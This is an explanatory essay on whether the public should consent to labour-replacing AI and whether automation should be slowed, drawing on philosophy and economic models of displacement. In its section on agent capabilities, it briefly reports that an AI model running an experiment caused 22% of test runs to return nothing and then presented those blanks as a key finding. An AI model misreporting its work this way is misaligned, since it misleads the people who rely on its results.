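# Public consent and the pace of deploying labour-replacing AI

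## What is being asked for, and who decides now

Several companies are trying to build AI that can do most or all paid work. Some people think the public should agree first, some think such systems should enter the economy slowly whatever the public thinks, and others think delay would do more harm than the systems themselves. The disagreement is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because "slowing AI" and "consenting to AI" can each mean several different decisions.

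### Tools and replacements

A labour-replacing system is an AI system that does a whole job in place of a person. A robotaxi is an example because it carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, whereas a navigation app is a tool for a driver who still does the job, perhaps with less need to know the streets. The ride-hailing company Uber has itself warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026). Losing a job, or hours, because a machine now does the work is called displacement. A driver whose week shrinks from fifty hours to twenty for this reason has been displaced, even if nobody has dismissed them.

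The line between tool and replacement is less clear than the example suggests. Tools can displace people too, since an app that lets each driver carry more passengers may leave a firm needing fewer drivers. A general-purpose AI model can also be a tool in one office and a replacement in the next, depending on how the employer uses it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, found both uses in its own work. When Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, a person still had to find and fix the mistakes in most of the output. But for basic charts, the best model produced an acceptable result at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Making a chart is only a small part of a job, but an employer can hand over such tasks one at a time without ever deciding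 to replace anyone.

The most far-reaching goal is full automation, a state in which machines can do virtually all paid work more cheaply than people. At least one company is pursuing it. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched a San Francisco startup to enable "the full automation of the economy". They estimated its potential market from total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success. The simulations are meant to include the difficult parts of a job, such as handling interruptions, working with colleagues and completing assignments that have no clear measure of success. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu told an audience in 2025, according to Tech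 Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which cites *The New York Times*. The company is starting with white-collar work, which needs no robots, Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Dyos also names other startups, including Artisan and Mercor, that aim to automate particular departments or tasks.

The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, commits the company to trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sounds similar to Mechanize's goal, but it describes a level of ability, whereas Mechanize is selling the replacement of workers. Whether firms would replace people with AGI also depends on factors such as price, law and what customers will accept. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, rejects the aim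 of replacing workers altogether. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and writes that Anthropic tries to steer customers towards doing more with the staff they have. He also thinks there is a decent chance that AI will cause significant lasting job loss anyway. If he is right, a developer's intentions are a poor guide to how its models will affect employment.

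Much of the public argument concerns superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. But an economy could lose a great many jobs to systems that never reach that threshold, such as robotaxis, and a rule that covered only superintelligence would not apply to them.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The nonprofit METR rates agents by their time horizon: the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it expects the agent to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that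 take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models had improved at this task within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

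An AI that can complete a week-long test task cannot necessarily do a week of somebody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly warns against that inference. Its tasks suit a newcomer who knows nothing of the workplace and come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most real jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. Tests closer to employment support this warning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the employee standard. In October the two leading models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch judges its employees' work, which Hong and colleagues count as a failure because a manager would reject or send back every one of those pieces. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra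 gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the blanks as a key finding about those models.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, and scores on it have risen faster. It uses 240 real freelance projects, from architectural design to video animation, which took humans a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 16.1% of the projects it attempted in mid-2026, against 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Some of the gain came from giving Fable 5 a larger budget than its rivals and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for correction. Employers can do the same, though, so the figure is a fair guide to what they can buy. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged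 AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where the computer is one part of the work. On this evidence, agents in late 2026 can take over many tasks and some whole commissions, but few complete jobs.

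### Four questions

Whether to build such systems at all is a question about development, the work of creating a system and improving its abilities. Lazar and Pascal ask the most general form of this question in *AGI and Democracy*: whether the pursuit of AGI is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". A public that answered no would be restricting laboratory research, and would forgo whatever else the technology might have done, for instance in medicine, as well as avoiding its effects on jobs.

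Deployment is putting a system to use in the economy, and a public may reasonably treat it differently from development. A city can let engineers perfect a robotaxi on a test track and still keep it off the streets. This boundary is harder to enforce for software. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, so a model can be at work inside the firm that made it before anyone outside has seen it. OpenAI also treats release as part of learning how to build. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, defends what the company calls iterative deployment, in which society adapts to each new level of capability before encountering the next. On that view, a ban on deployment would remove one way to develop the technology safely.

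The speed of AI can refer to how fast capabilities advance or how fast employers adopt them. Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of capabilities without halting development, and it would not necessarily slow displacement. Even if every laboratory stopped tomorrow, employers could spend years finding jobs that today's models can do. Capabilities could also advance quickly while firms were slow to adopt them. Someone who fears losing control of AI will mostly want to slow the laboratories, while someone concerned with a taxi driver's chances of finding other work should care more about how quickly fleets switch to driverless cars.

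The last question, who decides, is independent of the other three. Someone can believe that rapid automation would be best for everyone and still think it wrong for a few firms to bring it about without asking the public. Someone who wants automation slowed can also accept a regulator doing so without consulting anyone.

Consent belongs to this last question. Public consent is authorisation by the people affected, given collectively through a recognised procedure such as a vote or an act of parliament. Public buy-in is broad public support, which can exist without formal authorisation, just as a parliament can authorise something most voters dislike. The difference matters when interpreting current demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence and makes "strong public buy-in" one of two conditions for lifting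 it, but specifies no procedure. People also infer tacit consent from conduct. On this reasoning, a passenger who takes a robotaxi has consented to robotaxis, but the taxi driver who lost the fare has not.

### Who decides at present

Developers decide what to build, which abilities to train for, and when to release the result, while investors decide whether to fund the work. Mechanize needed only a few backers, including Patrick Collison and Nat Friedman, and no public body had to approve its aim.

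Employers then decide what to adopt and whether to use it to replace workers or as a tool for them. Amodei describes his company's business customers as choosing between using AI to find new revenue with their existing workforce and using it to cut costs, which often means employing fewer people. Workers covered by a union contract or a works council may have a right to bargain or be consulted. Elsewhere the employer decides alone. An employer's customers have some influence through what they buy, but people who are neither staff nor customers have almost none.

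Legislatures mostly act after AI is deployed. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI may go from an amusing toy to something that reshapes the economy. He adds that lawmakers had little idea what to legislate against while the effects were still invisible. The state laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois are transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, but leave the decision to release with the developer. Driverless taxis are a partial exception, since many places require a permit before one may carry passengers, but the permit is mainly about road safety and has little to do with drivers' livelihoods.

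Amodei now wants governments to be able to block a model's release, but only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He would address job loss with other measures, such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. So a developer could still decide when to release a model that could do the work of every accountant in the country, as long as the model passed tests for those four dangers.

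The heads of the leading companies do not defend this arrangement. Altman, who runs OpenAI, writes that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and should be "not just made by AI labs". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says that societies and institutions, "not only" the companies, should shape the future. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Altman's essay does not name a vote, body or procedure through which a public could say no, and without one his principle leaves the decision with the companies.

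### The main positions

Advocates of public consent argue that companies should not build labour-replacing AI until the public has authorised it or, in a milder version, that they should not deploy it until then. Others want to slow down for economic reasons. They argue that firms automate without accounting for the costs to other people, and that a slower pace would give workers time to adjust and everyone time to learn from early effects. Advocates of rapid deployment, including Mechanize's founders, expect automation to bring abundance and higher living standards, and see delay as a loss to everyone who would have benefited. Supporters of pacing want companies and governments to agree on limits to how fast capabilities advance, mainly for safety. By September 2026 they included both Amodei and Altman, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

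## The case for requiring public consent

People can demand public consent to labour-replacing AI without predicting that it will turn out badly. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an online essay from 2023, gives the example of a stranger who drugs a short-sighted man in an alley and corrects his vision while he is unconscious. The man has a complaint even if he wakes up with perfect sight, because the stranger took away his choice. Advocates of public consent have the same complaint about full automation.

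Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Labour-replacing systems, if companies succeed in building and selling them widely, would change nearly everyone's income and bargaining power.
2. That change would be hard to undo.
3. The people affected could not opt out.
4. Nobody may impose a change of this kind without authorisation from those who will bear it.
5. The public has given no such authorisation.

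If all five are true, companies should not go ahead until the public has agreed.

### How well the premises hold up

Most people live on wages, and they have some power over an employer because the employer needs their work. A machine that can do the same job limits the pay they can demand. If a system does an hour of an accountant's work for five dollars, an employer who cares only about cost will not pay an accountant much more than that for the hour, so accountants who keep their jobs lose bargaining power too. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. The aggression essay predicts that AGI will leave no such tasks, and says a worker's last advantage might be a body that costs less than a robot, which would give them little bargaining power.

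The claim about nearly everyone's income applies to full automation, the goal that Mechanize has announced, but not to most individual products. Agents in late 2026 can do many tasks but few complete jobs, and a fleet of robotaxis weakens the position of drivers but hardly affects nurses. This is a problem for the argument, because no company will launch full automation on a particular day. If full automation comes, it will come through many thousands of separate purchases, each affecting too few people to seem to need the public's permission. Advocates of consent therefore have to argue that the public must authorise the whole project of replacing human work, and then find a way to tell which products belong to it.

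The main reason to think the change would last is competition. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. In his example, a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions has to hand over more and more decisions to keep up. He thinks people would eventually be no more able to turn these systems off than to turn off "oil companies, social media, the internet, or capitalism". A government could still order taxi firms to go back to human drivers, but this would get harder each year as drivers found other work and passengers got used to lower fares.

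Competition also makes it hard to opt out. Anyone can refuse to use a chatbot, but a translator who refuses still has to compete with translators who use one, and still loses the clients who no longer hire translators. The aggression essay compares this to the internet, which a person could ignore in 1990. By 2023, someone without it would have had trouble finding a job, a home or a date.

The moral premise is the most disputed. The essay defends it with an imagined bet. You may stake your own life on a gamble that could make you rich, but if you stake mine as well, I am entitled to a say. However, being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer affects all four men, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. Similarly, a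 grocer has no veto over a supermarket opening next door, even if it could put the grocer out of business.

An advocate of consent can accept both examples. The grocer lost under rules of competition that he had some say in as a voter, and he can still earn a living at something else. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) distinguishes consent to a process from agreement with each outcome. A citizen may dislike the result of a vote and still have agreed to settle matters by voting. Similarly, people who accept a market economy have arguably agreed to the risk of losing a particular job. It is much less clear that they have agreed to an economy in which hardly anyone's work is worth paying for, since few voters or lawmakers had that possibility in mind when the rules took shape. The moral premise is therefore quite plausible for full automation but weak for a single new product that puts some people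 out of work.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have "not once" asked the public. It contrasts this with Altman's early plan to let people "elect representatives to a new governance board". A legislature can leave something legal simply because it has not considered it, and Amodei's remark that lawmakers had little idea what to legislate against suggests that this is what happened. That weakens a reply the companies could make, which is that they act within the law and that a legislature has permitted whatever it leaves legal.

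### Who holds which version

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is both public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" among the concerns behind the demand, but the ban covers only superintelligence.

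Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, set a much lower threshold. They define AGI as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human, which is roughly the point at which machines could compete for most desk jobs. They want a "democratic greenlight" before anyone pursues it. They welcome some laboratories' efforts to involve the public in decisions about how models behave, but they distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, because a company that accepts inputs still decides which questions to ask. They also expect that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, investors' interests will determine its priorities, whatever its legal structure. They would therefore add a publicly funded developer, an AI "public option", alongside the private ones.

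They also think a country could lose its democracy by choice. A system better than people at most cognitive tasks would be better at many tasks of government, and citizens might hand these over one by one until elections decided very little. The public could thus consent to something that ended its ability to consent to anything else. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. If Mill's reasoning applies to whole societies, no vote could authorise some forms of AGI, however large the majority.

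Aguirre considers consent necessary but not enough. He writes in Keep The Future Human that the debate sidelines nearly all of humanity, calls this "deeply wrong", and urges the groups that AGI will affect to demand a place in it. But he would also require that AGI be under control and be kept from developing into superintelligence. He thinks these conditions cannot be met at present and concludes that nobody should build AGI. He adds that safety rules cannot replace consent where jobs are concerned, because an employer who replaces staff with a model is using it as intended. Developers can train the model to refuse to help build a bomb, but no safeguard will stop it from being used to replace workers.

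The aggression essay reaches a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. Its author expects that many people, and some governments with nuclear weapons, would resist even a well-behaved AGI because it would spread its makers' values at the expense of other people's. The essay recommends building only specialised tools that leave people in charge of the goals.

Some academic proposals are milder. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the principle that people should have input into decisions that affect them, which it traces to the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas. From this it derives a right to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what objectives they pursue, and how people can seek redress. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that societies treat future technologies as collective "experiments in living", with decision-makers accountable to everyone whose rights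 are at stake. Rights to deliberate and to hold decision-makers to account are weaker than a right to refuse, because a company could respect both and still go ahead against the wishes of most of the people it had heard.

### What would count as consent

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) relies on three kinds of consent. People leave the state of nature and form a political community by unanimous consent, since nobody can be made a member against their will. After that the majority decides for everyone, because a community has to move in one direction and getting every individual to agree to each decision is close to impossible. People born later consent tacitly by living in the country or even by travelling on its roads.

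Requiring unanimous consent is attractive because it wrongs nobody, but it would stop almost every technology. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to an invention, independently of the others. The chance that a city of a million people contains no objector is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Among eight billion people there would be about 8,000 objectors, and any one of them could block the invention. Some would object sincerely, as candle-makers might have objected to electric light, while others would hold out for payment. The aggression essay describes an inventor about to switch on a powerful and obedient AGI while everyone on Earth files past with a gun and permission to shoot, and guesses that the inventor would be dead before the hundredth person. It also concedes that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention.

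One scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an individual consent requirement that applies only to AGI. A taboo stops any autonomous AGI from affecting a person who has not agreed to the effect in advance. The AGI may act freely in contained settings, or suggest actions to a human who approves them and takes responsibility, but it may not run robots in public or post on social media by itself. This taboo might do little to protect workers' jobs, because an AGI could suggest closing a department and a manager's approval would formally make the layoffs a human decision.

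A majority vote is much easier to obtain, but it does not give each person's consent. If 60% of a city votes for robotaxis because fares will fall, the drivers still lose their living against their will. At most they have consented to the voting, and Locke's critics doubt even that. David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor man who cannot afford to leave his country no more consents to its government than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain. If Hume is right, a majority's authority must come from something other than consent. The usual answer is fairness, since people who must live under one rule and cannot agree on it should each have an equal say. That is enough for the consent argument, which requires collective authorisation, not the agreement of every taxi driver.

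Philosophers also discuss hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to under fair conditions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up John Rawls's version, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides how the choice will affect them personally. Someone who did not know whether they would be a taxi driver or a shareholder in a robotaxi company might accept automation, but only if drivers were sure of a share in the gains. This is a useful test of whether the terms of a deployment are fair. But Ronald Dworkin said of Rawls's hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all", and a deployment that passes the test still lacks the public's authorisation.

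### Which public, and how large a majority

The maxim "what touches all should be approved by all" comes from Roman law, where it applied to the joint guardians of a child. Edward I of England quoted it in a summons to parliament in 1295. Its modern version is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision is circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who has a vote. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. That is absurd for most decisions, and many people take it as a reason to reject the principle.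 It is less absurd for full automation, which might affect almost everyone.

No existing electorate comes close to including everyone affected by labour-replacing AI. Children, who would live with the consequences for longest, cannot vote anywhere. The companies nearest to building these systems are mostly American, so a vote in Congress would carry the most weight, but it would leave out the great majority of those affected. Other countries can ban the systems on their own territory, but this only partly protects their workers. A call-centre worker in Manila can lose her job because a bank in Ohio has bought an AI system. Her government cannot ban that system, because it is not deployed in the Philippines. Goodin also discusses second-best remedies, such as limits on what a country may do to outsiders and compensation when it harms them. Compensation would probably help this worker more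 than one vote among billions.

The size of the majority matters too. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that as the share of people who must agree rises, each person runs less risk that others will impose a loss on them, but agreement takes more time and bargaining. The best threshold minimises the sum of these expected losses and the time and effort spent reaching agreement. By this reasoning, a change that could take away most people's income and would be hard to reverse should need more than a bare majority, as constitutional amendments often do.

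However, a higher threshold favours whatever happens when the vote fails. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind settle a tie. A two-thirds requirement breaks the second of these conditions, which gives whoever writes the question a good deal of power over the result. A 40% minority can keep the technology out if two thirds must approve before companies may deploy it, but can let it in if two thirds must approve a ban.

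### Is using AI a way of consenting to it?

About 100 million people chose to use ChatGPT within two months of its launch. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, thinks societies decide on technologies through this kind of adoption. He told Fortune (2025) that he had never seen everyone decide on a technology together. In his view, people have a right to build and offer a product, others have a right to adopt it, and "broadly, the market can choose". He expects AI to be built unless large numbers of people across several industries and governments say no. In *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, an excerpt from their book *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato are similarly optimistic that AI need not take away people's autonomy or sense of purpose.

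Using an AI product does not amount to tacit consent to replacing human labour. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons sets out when silence or conduct can count as consent, using the example of a meeting at which the chairman announces a plan and asks for objections. Silence then means consent only if those present know that their agreement is in question, have a reasonable time to object, know when that time ends, can object easily, and will not suffer badly for doing so. Nobody has told a person who asks a chatbot to plan a week's meals that by using it she approves of replacing human labour. If she refused to use it, no one would take that as an objection, and if her employer expects her to use AI, she could lose her job for refusing. Others, such as a taxi driver who loses a fare to a robotaxi, are affected without using the product.

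But Hoffman's argument does not really depend on consent, because if people have a right to build and buy things, they do not need permission from bystanders. One reader made a similar reply to *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, defending a liberal society in which people may build and sell technologies as long as they obey the law. This challenges the moral premise directly and is a more serious objection than the claim about users. Hoffman accepts that the right has limits, since he told Fortune that cigarettes and opioids are a harder case. Those products mainly harm the people who use them. If a freedom can be restricted to protect willing buyers, it would be odd never to restrict it to protect people who bought nothing, so the disagreement is over whether losing one's livelihood is a harm that others may prevent by law or a normal result of competition. Most market economies treat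 it as competition when it happens to one trade at a time, and perhaps help the losers, but no country has had to decide how to treat it when it happens to most trades at once.

### Precedent and expertise

The same reader objected that, by the aggression essay's reasoning, industrialisation would also have been wrong. Nobody asked handloom weavers whether they accepted the power loom, and their great-grandchildren were far better off for it. If inventors had needed public permission, they might often have been refused, and most people would now be poorer.

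Advocates of consent answer that for most of history it was hardly possible to consult a whole population, so inventors' failure to try is weak evidence about whether they should have. Societies have also held back some technologies, which shows that a technology's arrival can depend on choice. Lazar and Pascal mention human cloning. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on limits to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and treaties restrict nuclear and biological weapons. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

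These restrictions are less helpful as precedents for consent over jobs. Scientists, not voters, set the limits at Asilomar, and governments negotiated the treaties. The restrictions addressed physical danger or moral objections to the technology itself, not wages. So someone who wants the public to authorise labour-replacing AI is asking for something new, and should probably say so. They have to argue that AI is a larger change than the power loom and would leave people fewer other ways to earn a living. If automation turns out to resemble earlier waves, with new jobs replacing old ones, the comparison with industrialisation is a good reason not to require consent.

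The public can decide whether to deploy labour-replacing AI even though it does not understand how the models work, because the decision is largely about values. Engineers can explain what a system will be able to do, and economists can estimate what will happen to wages, but neither has special authority on whether people should want to live without paid work, or on how much risk a society should take for greater wealth. Voters who do not understand ballistics or reactor design still elect the governments that decide on war and nuclear power. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly leaves safety to scientists and leaves the public to decide only whether it wants the technology.

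The division is harder to draw for jobs. Whether someone wants full automation depends on whether new work would appear and who would receive the profits. Economists disagree about both, so nobody could give the public the facts needed for a fully informed choice. In medicine, a patient can validly consent to an experimental treatment whose outcome no doctor can predict, provided she knows it is an experiment, knows what could go wrong, and can withdraw. A public could accept an uncertain economic future on the same terms, but the right to withdraw would be of little use if the change were as hard to undo as supporters of required consent claim.

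### Delay also happens without consent

If the public withholds its approval, a drug that AI would have helped to discover in 2030 might not arrive until 2035. A patient who dies in 2032 for lack of that drug may have voted against the delay. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Delay could also harm people in exhausting jobs, who might have been glad to see a machine take over if they had another source of income, and poor families, who might have gained from cheaper services. The people who bear these losses have not agreed to them, however large the losses turn out to be.

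One reply relies on the difference between harming people and failing to help them. The stranger in the alley wrongs the man he operates on, while a surgeon who never meets that man does not. But a ban does more than fail to help, because it uses the law to stop willing developers from serving willing customers. It is closer to blocking an ambulance than to declining to drive one. Another reply is that a society can end a delay whenever it likes but may be unable to reverse a deployment. This is a real difference for the society as a whole, but it makes no difference to the patient who died in 2032.

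A public could try to avoid the conflict by approving AI for drug research but not for replacing staff. This would keep some of the benefits, though not those that come from replacing people, such as cheaper taxi rides. It would also need rules about how AI is used, since one general-purpose model can do both.

The objection defeats any rule that no one may suffer a loss without agreeing to it, since such a rule would forbid both deployment and delay. There is still good reason to decide collectively, through a procedure in which the taxi driver and the patient both count, if each option imposes losses on people who have not agreed to them. But the demand for a collective decision does not automatically favour waiting. Lazar and Pascal would have companies stop until the public approves, and Hoffman would let them continue until the public objects. Consent cannot settle which of these should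 apply before anyone has voted, because under either one people will bear losses they never accepted. That choice depends on how large the losses are on each side and how many of them a later decision could repair.

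## The case for slower automation: workers' adjustment and firms' incentives

Some of the harm from automation depends on how fast it happens. If a city's taxi fleets go driverless over thirty years, most of today's drivers can keep working until they retire, and fewer young people will take up the trade. If the fleets switch in three years, thousands of drivers will be looking for other work at once. Several economists argue that automation happens too fast when left to the market, even when it makes nearly everyone richer in the end. Some point to the trouble workers have changing jobs, and others to the customers firms lose when people lose their wages. Neither argument depends on whether the public has consented to the automation.

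### Workers who are slow to move

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model an economy as a set of islands, each representing a kind of job. A new technology arrives on some islands and makes the same product as the workers there, at a cost that falls every year. Wages on those islands fall with it, while wages elsewhere rise. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a constant rate, which represents the time it takes to find another job or learn the skills for it. Eventually they have all left and earn more than they did at the start, so the harm occurs during the transition.

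Lehr and Restrepo ask how heavily a government should tax the technology during those years if it has no other way to help. For each group of workers they multiply three quantities, and they add up the results over all groups to get the tax rate:

(the group's total wages ÷ spending on the technology) × (the extra value of a dollar to the group) × (the response of the group's wage)

The extra value of a dollar is how much more a dollar matters to someone in the group than to the average person. This extra value is large if the group's living standards have dropped and its members cannot borrow. The wage response is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%. As workers leave the disrupted islands, total wages there shrink and the tax falls to zero.

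At least a small tax is worthwhile because the last machine a firm buys barely pays for itself. If the firm does without it, the economy loses almost nothing, but wages on the disrupted islands stay a little higher and money goes to people who need it more. As the tax rises, firms give up machines that are more useful, and at some point the lost output outweighs the gain. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo use similar reasoning in their work on American taxes to support an automation tax, a charge on replacing human work with machines. They argue that the last tasks firms automate add little to productivity but still put people out of work.

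Lehr and Restrepo apply their model to clerical, sales, production and transport jobs in the United States. By 2007, people who had held these routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind similar workers in other jobs. To reproduce this gap, the model has to assume that only 2.7% of workers leave disrupted jobs each year. At that rate, ignoring retirement, half of them would still be there after about 26 years. A government that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would have taxed automation at 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 and then phased the tax out. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that, without the tax, automation made the disrupted workers 1–3% worse off and everyone else 8% better off. The tax would have improved the disrupted workers' position by two to four percentage points, leaving them modestly better off overall, and reduced the gains of the other workers, who were the majority, by one or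 two points.

The best schedule also depends on whether people can save. If they can, the model's best policy keeps the technology out almost entirely for about five years, so that workers can save and move before their wages fall. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology and committing to deploy it gradually six years later. A taxi driver who knew in 2026 that robotaxis would arrive in 2032 could put off buying a new car or start training as an electrician.

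Such a promise is useful only if people believe it. In 1990 Colombia planned to cut its tariffs gradually, but it made most of the cuts within two years, partly because reformers feared that opponents would stop a slow programme halfway. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Colombian workers left the exposed industries at about 3% a year, and conclude that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level in 2000. Workers would have had to leave at 20% a year to justify the speed of the actual reform. Their calculation leaves out the risk that opponents would have stopped a slower reform. A government that slows automation faces the opposite risk, because the firms it protects from competition with machines may lobby to make a temporary tax permanent.

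The adjustment argument supports slowing the deployment of AI, but not AI research. When Lehr and Restrepo halved the speed at which the technology improves in their model, people were on average 0.42% worse off, even with no automation tax in place. A tax protects the same workers as slower research does, but it also raises money and lets firms use the machines where they are most valuable, without making the machines any worse.

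### Workers who cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax depends on the government caring about how income is shared. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation even if the government does not care about this. In their model, when firms automate an occupation, its workers get occasional chances to move to another. Some are unemployed or retrain first, and all who move permanently lose some productivity because not all of their skills carry over. Their income falls at first and then partly recovers. They want to borrow against their higher future income but cannot, and they have no insurance against the automation of their occupation.

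A driver in this position needs a thousand dollars this year far more than the same sum in ten years. The taxi company, meanwhile, compares the early costs of automation with its later gains at the market interest rate, which suits shareholders who are not short of cash. So firms automate in a way that leaves displaced workers' incomes lowest just when they most need the money. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could in principle make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. It would tax automation to keep up displaced workers' early income, and slow their movement into other occupations to keep up wages there.

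In practice governments are not very good at steering workers between occupations, so Beraja and Zorzi allow only the tax on automation in their more realistic model of the American economy since 1980. Without the tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best tax lengthens this to 22 years. It starts at about 5% of investment in automation, rises to about 6.5% over a decade and then falls to nearly nothing by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The average gain is 0.20%.

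That is a small gain for a policy that would delay automation by years. The estimate has also changed a lot. The 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4%, twenty times as much. The case for some slowing is therefore stronger than the case for any particular estimate of its benefit.

AI might raise or lower the figure. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when the wage gap between automated and other jobs grew faster than it did after 1980, as it might if AI spreads quickly. But they point out that AI for language tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. Their argument therefore applies more to a taxi driver with no savings than to a corporate lawyer who has paid off a mortgage. It also assumes that firms act for wealthy shareholders, and would be weaker if workers had seats on the board.

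### Firms that lose one another's customers

Workers are also customers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms will automate too many of their customers' jobs, even if every firm can foresee the consequences.

Suppose ten identical firms share a market equally. Each pays a worker 10 for a task that AI could do for 7. Each worker spends the whole 10 on the ten firms' products and would find no other income after losing the job. If one firm automates the task, it saves 3, but the ten firms' combined sales fall by 10. The firm that automated bears only a tenth of this loss, so it gains 3 − 1 = 2, while the other nine lose 1 each. Together, the ten firms are 7 worse off. If every firm automates one task, each saves 3 and loses 10 in sales, so each ends up 7 poorer than if they had all kept their workers.

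Knowing this does not change a firm's incentive to automate. If its rivals keep their workers, it gains 2 by automating. If its rivals all automate, it loses 9 in sales either way, but recovers 2 by automating too. Automating is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

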